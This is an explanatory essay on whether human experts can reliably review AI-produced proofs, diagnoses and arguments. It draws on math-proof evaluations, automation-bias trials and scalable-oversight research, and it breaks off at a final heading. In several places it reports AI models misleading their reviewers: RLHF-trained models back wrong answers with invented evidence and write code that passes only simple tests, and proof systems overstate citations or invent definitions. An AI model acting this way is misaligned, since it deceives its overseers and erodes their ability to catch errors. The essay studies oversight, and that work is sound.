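# Can human experts still check AI arguments that exceed their own competence?

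## What expert review is supposed to catch, and how to tell whether it does

In expert review, a person with recognised training in a subject examines an argument and accepts or rejects it. Journals, hospitals and courts have long relied on this practice. It is also the usual safeguard when an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a proof, a diagnosis, a research paper or a policy argument, which an expert reads before anyone acts on it. The practice developed for work by people, and the reviewer typically knew about as much as the author, often more. AI systems now produce some arguments that their reviewers could not have written, and it is unclear how reliable a reviewer's approval is in those cases.

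In the autumn of 2026, five physicists had to decide whether an AI's proof was correct. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had proved that Yang–Mills theory "exists". Physicists use the theory's equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and an existence proof would show that the equations are mathematically sound. The question is the first part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The model's proof ran to 1,147 pages. OpenAI left it with the five physicists, all outsiders. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that they said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they wrote "we do not claim to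 fully understand" the long text. They relied instead on a second version, about a million lines of code for a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language), and checked that the code corresponded to the problem.

Within two days, a critic disputed the result. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes the official statement of the prize problem, which excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless its author also establishes further properties of the theory. According to the post, the model produced this weak kind of proof. If that is right, OpenAI's announcement could be wrong even if every line of the code is valid, because the error is in the step from "this theorem holds" to "this settles part of the prize problem". Such an error is a flaw, meaning a false premise or an invalid step that leaves the conclusion unsupported, even if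 the conclusion is true.

The physicists' difficulty had to do with their expertise margin, which is how far a reviewer's competence on the question exceeds the system's. A senior clinician reading a student's diagnosis has a large margin. The margin can also be negative, as it probably is for people judging a text they do not claim to understand.

### Three ways to check

A reviewer can follow an argument's steps, test its conclusion independently, or trust its source. Most reviews mix the three. In the Yang–Mills case, the physicists trusted the software to check the steps and focused on whether the code matched the problem.

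Following the steps is the only one of these methods in which the reviewer looks directly for flaws, and it requires the most competence. An independent test can require very little. A reviewer who cannot follow the design of a water pump can still switch it on. But the test checks only the conclusion, so a bad argument for a true conclusion will pass. A test would not have helped the five physicists. Physicists already took the existence of Yang–Mills theory for granted because its predictions match experiment, but mathematicians lacked a sound argument for it. Trust in the source relies on how often the system has been right before and involves no check of the argument under review.

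### What an acceptance is worth

Two rates describe a reviewer. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of flawed arguments that the reviewer rejects. The acceptance rate for sound arguments, *a*, is the share of those that the reviewer lets through; the remainder, 1 − *a*, are false rejections, meaning rejections of sound arguments. A third number, *s*, belongs to the pile and not to the reviewer: it is the share of submitted arguments that are sound. The chance that an accepted argument is sound is then

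s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)(1 − d)).

In a hypothetical example, a system submits 100 arguments, of which 80 are sound (*s* = 0.8), and the reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones (*a* = 0.9).

| Detection rate | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Share of accepted arguments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 72 | 6 | about 92% |
| 0.3 | 72 | 14 | about 84% |
| 0.1 | 72 | 18 | 80% |

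In the bottom row, the review adds nothing. Before review, 80% of the arguments were sound, and the reviewer rejects one in ten of both the sound and the flawed ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by *a*/(1 − *d*). With *d* = 0.7, that factor is 3, so odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1. With *d* = 0.1, it is 1, so the odds stay the same. If *d* is lower still, acceptance slightly reduces the odds.

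Reviewers can easily see how strict they are, but not how well they tell flawed arguments from sound ones. The reviewer in the top row accepts 78 arguments out of 100, but so would somebody who accepted 78 at random, and that person's accepted pile would be no better than the original. Estimating *d* requires another way to know which arguments were flawed, either by planting faulty ones in the pile or by waiting for events to expose them.

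### When checking is easier than producing

Review might still work under a negative margin because checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. Solving a sudoku takes many trial placements, but anybody can compare a finished grid with the rules. The gap is far larger for factorisation. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that finding two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

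In principle, a proof is also easier to check than to write, because the author has to find the steps and the reader only has to confirm that each one follows. Some evidence supports this for very hard mathematics, though it comes from language models and not people. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions and judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. This comparison somewhat overstates how much easier checking is, since a model can judge a step correctly by guessing but can seldom write a correct step that way.

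Checking is often easy because someone has done work in advance. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the examples of competition problems, which are trivial to check with an answer key, and computer code, which a reviewer doesn't have to read if there is a thorough set of tests. An argument at the edge of what anybody knows has no answer key, and without such help, checking can take as much work as producing the answer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and following another programmer's code can take as long as writing one's own.

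The familiar examples also mislead a little, because people choose them for being easy to check. Some things are harder to check than to produce. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will. Wei gives the more everyday example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test.

Much professional work resembles the diet. A forecast can't be tested until its date arrives, and by then people have acted on it. A doctor can confirm that a diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms, but several diseases may fit them, and if nobody sees the patient again, nobody learns which one it was. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "shaky verification" for fields where people are better at making something than at checking it. Its examples are thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise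 before biologists could establish its long-term effects, and the complex debt securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash.

A literature synthesis is hard to check for a different reason. The reviewer could read the evidence, but comparing a summary with the original papers takes time, and *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on handing research to AI agents, warns that people under deadline pressure will skim. Even a patient comparison covers only what the synthesis cites, so a reviewer must already know the literature to notice a missing study. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for language models, between judging an item already in view and the harder task of listing every item that should be there.

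### Two ways for a check to fail

A detection rate combines two kinds of failure, since the check may be poor or the person may carry it out badly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) works out what follows from separating them. It starts from interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a far more powerful prover and decides whether to believe its claim. Here the prover is a large language model (LLM) and the verifier is a person with limited time, who asks for details and checks them.

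Let *q* be an upper limit on how often a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and let *c* be a lower limit on how often the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case a botched check always passes. A false claim therefore survives one check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q),

and the detection rate of that check is at least c(1 − q). To use invented numbers again, a check that exposes a false claim four times in five, carried out correctly nine times in ten, has a detection rate of at least 72%.

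Their running example is a conference timetable that an LLM claims is free of clashes. A single clash refutes the claim, so an organiser who finds a speaker booked for a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 can stop there. Accepting the claim takes far more checking. Suppose the timetable must meet 100 requirements and the organiser tests one at random each time. A timetable with a single clash would pass a faultless check 99 times in 100. If the organiser works correctly nine times in ten and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a faulty timetable, the timetable has to pass more than 300 checks. The organiser in the example has time for only 20, and a faulty timetable could still have about an 83% chance of passing them all.

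Each further check also increases the chance that the organiser will misread an entry and reject a sound timetable. The review must be long enough to keep false acceptances within tolerance but short enough to keep false rejections within tolerance, and for some tasks no length does both.

Several small checks can nevertheless beat a single complete one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to verify the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Redoing the multiplication is exact, so *q* is zero, but it is laborious, and they assume a person gets it right 93.8% of the time. That leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, above their 5% limit. The other way is to run five rounds of a quick randomised test that a wrong product passes at most half the time. After five rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3%, and a correct product still gets through at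 least 91% of the time. The result depends on how difficult the work is assumed to be. If the full multiplication took half the mental effort, it would also meet both targets. Nobody has yet measured these error rates in human reviewers, and the guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false, not to contested judgments.

The paper does include experiments in which a second LLM acted as the reviewer, and they show how much a detection rate can change with the difficulty of the material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers to questions and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 101 of 151 correct answers unchanged and only 7 of 47 wrong ones. Acceptance was useful evidence of correctness there, since 94% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 76% of all submitted answers. On 513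 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 24 of 96 correct answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones. Only 15% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 19% of all submitted answers, so acceptance was no evidence of correctness and perhaps slight evidence against it, although a gap of that size could just about be chance. Difficulty alone does not explain the result, because with GPT-5.5 defending and Gemini 3.1 Pro challenging, the reviewer accepted 73% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones on the same hard questions.

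The experiments also give a reason for caution about using planted flaws to measure *d*. When Zhang and colleagues instructed Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question, Haiku accepted the answer only 6% of the time, or 9% when Sonnet knew it faced a smaller model. Haiku accepted 15% of the natural mistakes Sonnet made on the same questions. There were only 47 natural mistakes, but the direction of the difference makes sense because a system's natural mistakes are concentrated in the questions it finds hard, and a weaker reviewer is likely to find them hard too.

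### The two positions

People who expect expert review to survive argue that a reviewer doesn't need to match the author's expertise. The post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the view that solutions are generally easy to verify, which would mean that people can safely delegate work they could not do themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people are poor at spotting subtle bugs in a large body of code, but that they can judge much more easily whether a bug is real once another model has pointed it out. Reviewers can also check a single premise, source or calculation in an argument that is too long to master. Many conclusions can eventually be tested directly, for example by running software or comparing a drug with a placebo. On this view, a negative expertise margin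 makes review slower and more dependent on well-chosen checks, but the detection rate stays high enough to be useful.

Those who expect expert review to fail answer that reviewers rarely work this way. With only an afternoon, reviewers judge by signs that used to go with competence, such as correct-looking working and the right vocabulary. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, describes the same habit in university mathematics, where examiners marked a worked integral because it was an easy proxy for understanding. Once an AI system can supply the working, it no longer shows that the student understands. Osano is writing about students, but the same problem arises when a reviewer infers soundness from a competent-looking page. Osano adds that some kinds of checking demand nearly the competence needed to do the work, which a reviewer with a negative margin lacks. *Trust but Verify* (2026)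 notes that LLM reviewers near the limit of their competence may both reject sound arguments and miss flawed ones, which would lower both *a* and *d*. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that better generation lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, while reviewers still have to check them one at a time. If careless submissions multiply, *s* drops, and if the same reviewers must get through all of them, *d* drops as well.

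## What experts catch while they know more than the system, and what changes when they do not

The best evidence that experts can tell sound AI arguments from flawed ones comes from First Proof, a series of tests that a group of mathematicians began in February 2026. The tests use problems that researchers have solved but not yet published, so an AI system can't have seen the answers in its training data. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that opened the series, explains that most of the first ten problems came from lemmas, the smaller results proved on the way to a main theorem. For each problem, a specialist already had a proof of at most five pages.

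The organisers tried the ten problems on AI systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI then published attempts by a model it was still training. After consulting experts, the company thought at least six were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of the six, and that proof turned out to be wrong. At least some of those experts had apparently missed the flaw.

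Nobody formally graded the first batch. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done alone. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it used human judgement to pick the best of a few attempts.

### The second batch

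For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. Each contributor supplied a problem that needed some nonstandard insight, with a complete proof of at most eight pages, and another specialist checked the proof. The contributors also tried their problems on several current models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. Two candidate problems dropped out at this stage because their answers followed quickly from published results.

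Four systems took part, each with up to 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check or improve the work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton.

The contributors suggested referees, and 30 specialists agreed to serve, three for each problem, for modest research funding. They met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and read submissions labelled with animal names, which hid the systems' identities. Two or three referees read each submission. They could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgements. The organisers then combined the reports into a single decision. Howlett (2026) notes in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that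 this process takes half a year or more for a typical proof.

A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees counted an error as minor if they were confident that a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to check the fix. A pass was almost entirely a judgement about correctness, because the organisers told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

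| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because server errors at OpenAI stopped it from answering one problem. Technical faults also disrupted Momus. In all, 17 of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission.

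Several of the 22 failures looked like finished proofs. On a problem about an equation for heat flow with random disturbances, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented a complete solution but misquoted a theorem at the decisive point. The theorem guarantees a certain property "almost everywhere", which allows for exceptions, but the proof needed it everywhere. All three referees rejected the solution, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. On a geometry problem, the same system quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. That paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed.

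Some flaws took much less work to find. Momus began its answer to the geometry problem with two inequalities about the dimensions of four-dimensional boxes. A referee multiplied every side length by a number *c* and saw that the left-hand sides grew by a factor of *c*⁴ and the right-hand sides by *c*⁵, so neither inequality could hold for boxes of every size.

The referees also recognised a proof that improved on the human one. ProofCouncil solved the heat-flow problem by a different route from the contributors and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. This is good evidence for the optimists' view that specialists can check an argument they could not have produced, although somebody already knew the answer to this problem.

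When referees disagreed, it was mostly over how serious a gap was. On a problem about matroids (abstract structures that generalise linear independence), ProofCouncil relied on a result that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the result was probably true, and after spending a long time on it they had some ideas for a proof. They debated whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions. Referees also had to judge whether answers were complete. One question asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. The contributors' own proof covered only probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that a full answer might be as hard as a conjecture that had been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for a different set of values, and all three referees passed its answer. Because some answers were borderline, Howlett gives ProofCouncil's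 score as "six or seven".

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI solution was "kind of a painful, thankless task". One referee found a UCLA proof essentially flawless but so tangled and unmotivated that it was difficult to check line by line. Another referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair a ProofCouncil submission whose approach was right.

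The second batch, though carefully run, does not provide a detection rate. The referees' decisions were the standard of correctness and the organisers planted no flaws, so a flawed proof that fooled every referee would appear in the table as a pass. The conditions were also about as favourable as expert review gets, because the problems had short known solutions and the referees worked in the right fields and had time set aside for the job.

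### When the reviewers are the authors

People who have just spent months on the same question probably have the largest advantage in expertise over an AI system. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used such people as graders. They gave AI agents the central research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation and prefer it to sending AI-written papers to blind peer review, which they consider overstretched and partly a matter of luck.

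The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. A reviewer who had checked only that the code ran and the experiments finished could have judged the work more favorably. These are only two cases, though, and authors who know their own answer may be slow to value a different one. First Proof's referees did accept unfamiliar routes, but they were grading proofs, which have a fixed target. Graders of an open-ended study have more room to prefer their own approach.

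### Where AI errors fall

Experience of marking students' work is a poor guide to where to look for mistakes in AI proofs. In the second batch, the systems tended to set out the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and pass over the hardest steps, sometimes with the remark that "standard arguments" were enough. The referee therefore had to treat the hardest step as unproved until it had been checked separately, and could not assume, as is reasonable with a colleague, that care over the routine parts meant similar care in the rest.

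Citations caused similar trouble. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a real result but overstate it, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. The mathematician Daniel Litt says that students make errors without trying to, whereas "the models are not very honest". Whether or not the model has a motive, if a proof depends on a cited theorem, the referee has to find the paper and compare the exact wording. In one problem, for instance, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and supported it with a paper older than the general definition.

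Agreement between two AI proofs can also mislead. On the probability problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both relied on two very similar lemmas that did not appear in the sources they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. The UCLA harness runs on the same model, so the two proofs were hardly independent, and their agreement is less reassuring than it would be between two colleagues working separately.

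The systems sometimes reported their own failures. ProofCouncil reported explicitly that it had not proved the geometry result, and the UCLA harness reported a gap in its answer on heat flow. Such reports save referees a lot of reading, and the scoring for First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, encouraged them. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result received zero. Siege, a system from Anthropic, left five of the ten problems blank.

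### The margin shrinks

The third batch also showed that the systems were quickly catching up with problems at this level. First Proof (2026) reports that 30 experts graded the answers over two days at Carnegie Mellon University, and that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, which now used GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, an academic harness, scored four, Siege scored three, and Humanize, which used a model anyone can download, scored zero. Because the problems and the scoring had changed, *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the second and third batches into a single success rate.

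A referee who accepted everything from ProofCouncil would have been right about nine answers out of ten. Careful reading was still useful because it identified the remaining one, but a single failure is almost no evidence of how often referees catch flaws. As systems improve, the organisers will need many more submissions to estimate that rate. The submissions may not get much easier to read. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, and the referees considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

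Williams told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the problems no system solved in the second batch tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas needed for the proof, but were not clearly harder than the others. A system that draws heavily on published work may therefore lose to a specialist on an unusual question and do very well on a neighbouring one.

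Some experts already report that they know less than the system on particular questions. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers says that GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, puts frontier models in his area at least level with "a solid and indefatigable PhD student". A supervisor can normally review such a student's work, but Gowers had not found the answers to his two problems himself. First Proof avoids this situation by using only problems that come with a human solution. Reviewers had no such solution for many of the 372 long-standing problems that OpenAI claimed to have solved in October, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing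 maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 came with machine-checkable code.

AI systems now outscore experts on tests outside mathematics too. On GPQA Diamond, the science questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored about 70%, below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 76%. Developers report scores above 90% for their strongest models. The questions are multiple choice, so a high score shows that a system can pick the right answer, but not that it can justify its choice. Still, an expert who would have got three in ten wrong has weak grounds for rejecting a system's answer just because it differs from their own.

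### When the experts' answers are wrong

Scores like these assume that the official answers are right. That assumption can fail even for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the collection, believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes its 12 June update, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

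A breakdown on the website systems-analysis.ru lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. On those figures, errors affected 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 38% of those in the research-level tier, so they were not confined to questions at the edge of what experts understand. Some corrections changed a problem's wording, so not every correction means that an expert had calculated the wrong answer. Still, the writers knew their subjects and other experts had vetted the problems, but many errors remained until a machine helped look for them.

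Humanity's Last Exam, the harder set in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, also has disputed answers. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used an AI literature-search tool and human experts to audit the exam's chemistry and biology questions, and found published evidence that conflicted with about 29% of the answers.

Wrong answer keys cause more trouble as systems improve. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts write a key for 100 questions and get ten wrong, and that a system gets five different ones wrong. The system and the key then disagree on 15 questions, and the key is wrong on ten of them. A reviewer who always sided with the key would reject ten correct answers to catch five mistakes. With an older system that got 40 questions wrong, the same reviewer would have caught 40 mistakes while rejecting ten correct answers. A key that is good enough to grade a weak system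 can therefore be misleading for a strong one.

### A model of the gap

None of this gives a general rule for how fast review deteriorates as the system pulls ahead. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, have tried to find one for AI systems that supervise other AI systems. They treat supervision as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent and rate both players on the Elo scale familiar from chess. On that scale, the chance that a player wins is

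1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where *D* is how far the player's rating is below the opponent's. Equal players each win half the time. A player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in 11.

In the model, each player has one rating for general ability and another for the particular oversight game. Below some level of general ability, a player is incompetent at the game, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above that level, the game rating rises linearly with general ability until the player is about as good as the game allows, and then it stays flat. The result depends on the difference between the players' game ratings, so two players could be far apart in general ability and still evenly matched at a simple task. For example, a patient person checking a finished sudoku would catch a repeated digit, however intelligent the opponent who tried to hide it. At the other extreme, someone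 with no training in algebraic geometry could learn a fair amount of it and still be useless as a referee.

Engels and colleagues then ask whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap in ability. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain works only if every overseer succeeds. In an invented example, checking is so much easier than deceiving that the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both players have equal general ability, and it loses one point of this advantage for every point by which the opponent is stronger. Over a gap of 400 points, a single overseer succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each overseer succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds about 85% of the time, but all four succeed only about 52% of the time.

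When they applied the theory to four games, success for chains of this kind across a general gap of 400 points varied widely:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Mafia is a party game in which a hidden group tries to avoid exposure, and Backdoor Code involves malicious code hidden in a program. Success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. With the same gap in general ability, overseers had roughly even odds in Debate but about one chance in ten in two other games, and that difference matters as much as the low rates. Similarly, a single figure for how far AI has overtaken experts would not show whether they can still review a proof, a diagnosis or a policy argument.

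The games are also a rough stand-in for expert review. In a game, the opponent is trying to beat the overseer, whereas many flaws in an AI proof are ordinary mistakes, which may be easier to find than deliberate deception. Human reviewers can consult a colleague, ask for a shorter argument or put the paper aside for a month. They can also decline to decide, which a game with a winner and a loser does not allow. On the other hand, players eventually learn who was in the mafia, while a wrong proof or a bad policy argument may look right for years. The ratings are also for language models, so we cannot tell from them how many points separate a mathematician from GPT-6 Astra, or where on the curve the mathematician would be.

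## How fluent writing gets past an expert's shortcuts

A specialist with two days to referee a 30-page proof closely reads the steps where arguments in the field usually go wrong and skims the rest. Referees decide what to skim partly by looking for signs of competence, such as correct technical terms, an argument arranged in the order the field expects, citations of the right papers, equations in standard notation and a confident tone. They tend to give a paper with all these signs the benefit of the doubt on routine passages, but if it misuses a basic term, they read all of it with suspicion.

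Like the worked integral in Osano's example, these signs were useful as long as they were hard to produce without knowing the subject. Anyone who could use the vocabulary of algebraic geometry correctly for 30 pages had normally spent years learning it, and had also learned to avoid elementary mistakes in that time. Language models learn the vocabulary and layout from professional writing in their training data, so their text is fluent, meaning easy to read and professionally polished, whether or not the argument is correct.

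The usefulness of a sign of quality depends on how much more often it appears in sound work than in unsound work. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer receives 100 sound texts and 100 unsound ones, and 80 of the sound texts and 20 of the unsound ones are polished. A polished text then has an 80% chance of being sound, compared with 50% for a text picked at random. If a writing tool raises the share of polished texts to 95% in both groups, a polished text has a 50% chance of being sound, so polish no longer helps the reviewer distinguish sound texts from unsound ones.

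| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sound texts that are polished | 80% | 95% |
| Unsound texts that are polished | 20% | 95% |
| Chance that a polished text is sound | 80% | 50% |
| Detection rate of a reviewer who goes by polish alone | 80% | 5% |

The reviewer in the bottom row follows the same rule in both columns. False rejections also fall, from 20% to 5%, so people who submit sound work have less reason to complain, even though the reviewer now misses nearly every flaw.

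Some signs are still useful if the reviewer checks them, as the First Proof referees did with citations, but checking takes the time the shortcut was supposed to save.

### A fake lecturer and a meaningless equation

People could imitate expertise long before AI, though it took some effort. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, coached him to lecture on game theory in medical education, and introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. The lecture was full of contradictions, invented words and conclusions that did not follow, but he delivered it with warmth and jokes. Three audiences, 55 people in all, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, saw him in person or on tape. Most rated the lecture favourably, and nobody spotted the hoax. They were trained professionals, but not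 in game theory, so they had little except the delivery to judge by.

Familiarity with a apparent sign of quality, such as an equation, seems to protect people from being misled by it. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts. He added a sentence to one of them with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. People with degrees in fields such as the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, who were used to equations, did not.

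AI developers can make the problem worse without meaning to. They commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answer people approve of. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affected evaluators who had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. The model did not get better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. The trained model backed wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. Those models are now old, and the evaluators had little time. But whenever training rewards approval, an evaluator who relies on appearances will reward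 a model equally for being right and for looking right.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Medicine has the most direct experiments on trained people, because researchers can plant an error in the AI's advice and see whether a doctor repeats it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

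*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians who received unaltered advice from a language model with physicians whose advice had planted errors. Three physicians who did not know which group they were marking scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group whose advice had planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

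The errors affected only half the cases, so these averages probably understate the effect of wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap in first-choice accuracy on the other three was about 29 points. Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have had this effect. A doctor who reads the wrong diagnosis in a textbook or hears it from a colleague may also repeat it, and the trial had no group that got the same errors from another source. It also had no group without advice. The comparison group had correct recommendations, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from the errors. The trial shows that a course on AI's weaknesses was not enough to make physicians catch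 planted errors reliably, but it doesn't show that they missed the errors because the source was a machine or because the machine wrote well.

Some evidence suggests that the source matters, though it doesn't come from doctors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, then discussed some of them with an adviser before answering again. In one experiment, participants went along with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. However, the human advisers were other participants, and a doctor might give more credit to a senior colleague.

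Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, can also occur without fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious it looks, but no persuasive argument for that category. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. None of the clinical studies the review identified had directly tested whether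 fluent language makes automation bias worse.

Qazi's group tested a remedy in a 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time the advice for every physician had deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw a nudge, which included ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

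The gain is useful, but the interval is wide and the trial can't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts. The trial also doesn't show that the physicians got better at finding flaws by reading. A red light marked where to be suspicious, so they could do better simply by trusting three other models over the first. The method probably works well on planted errors, since there is no particular reason for the other models to share them. If all the models are wrong about a disease in the same way, the light may be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

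### What a written explanation adds

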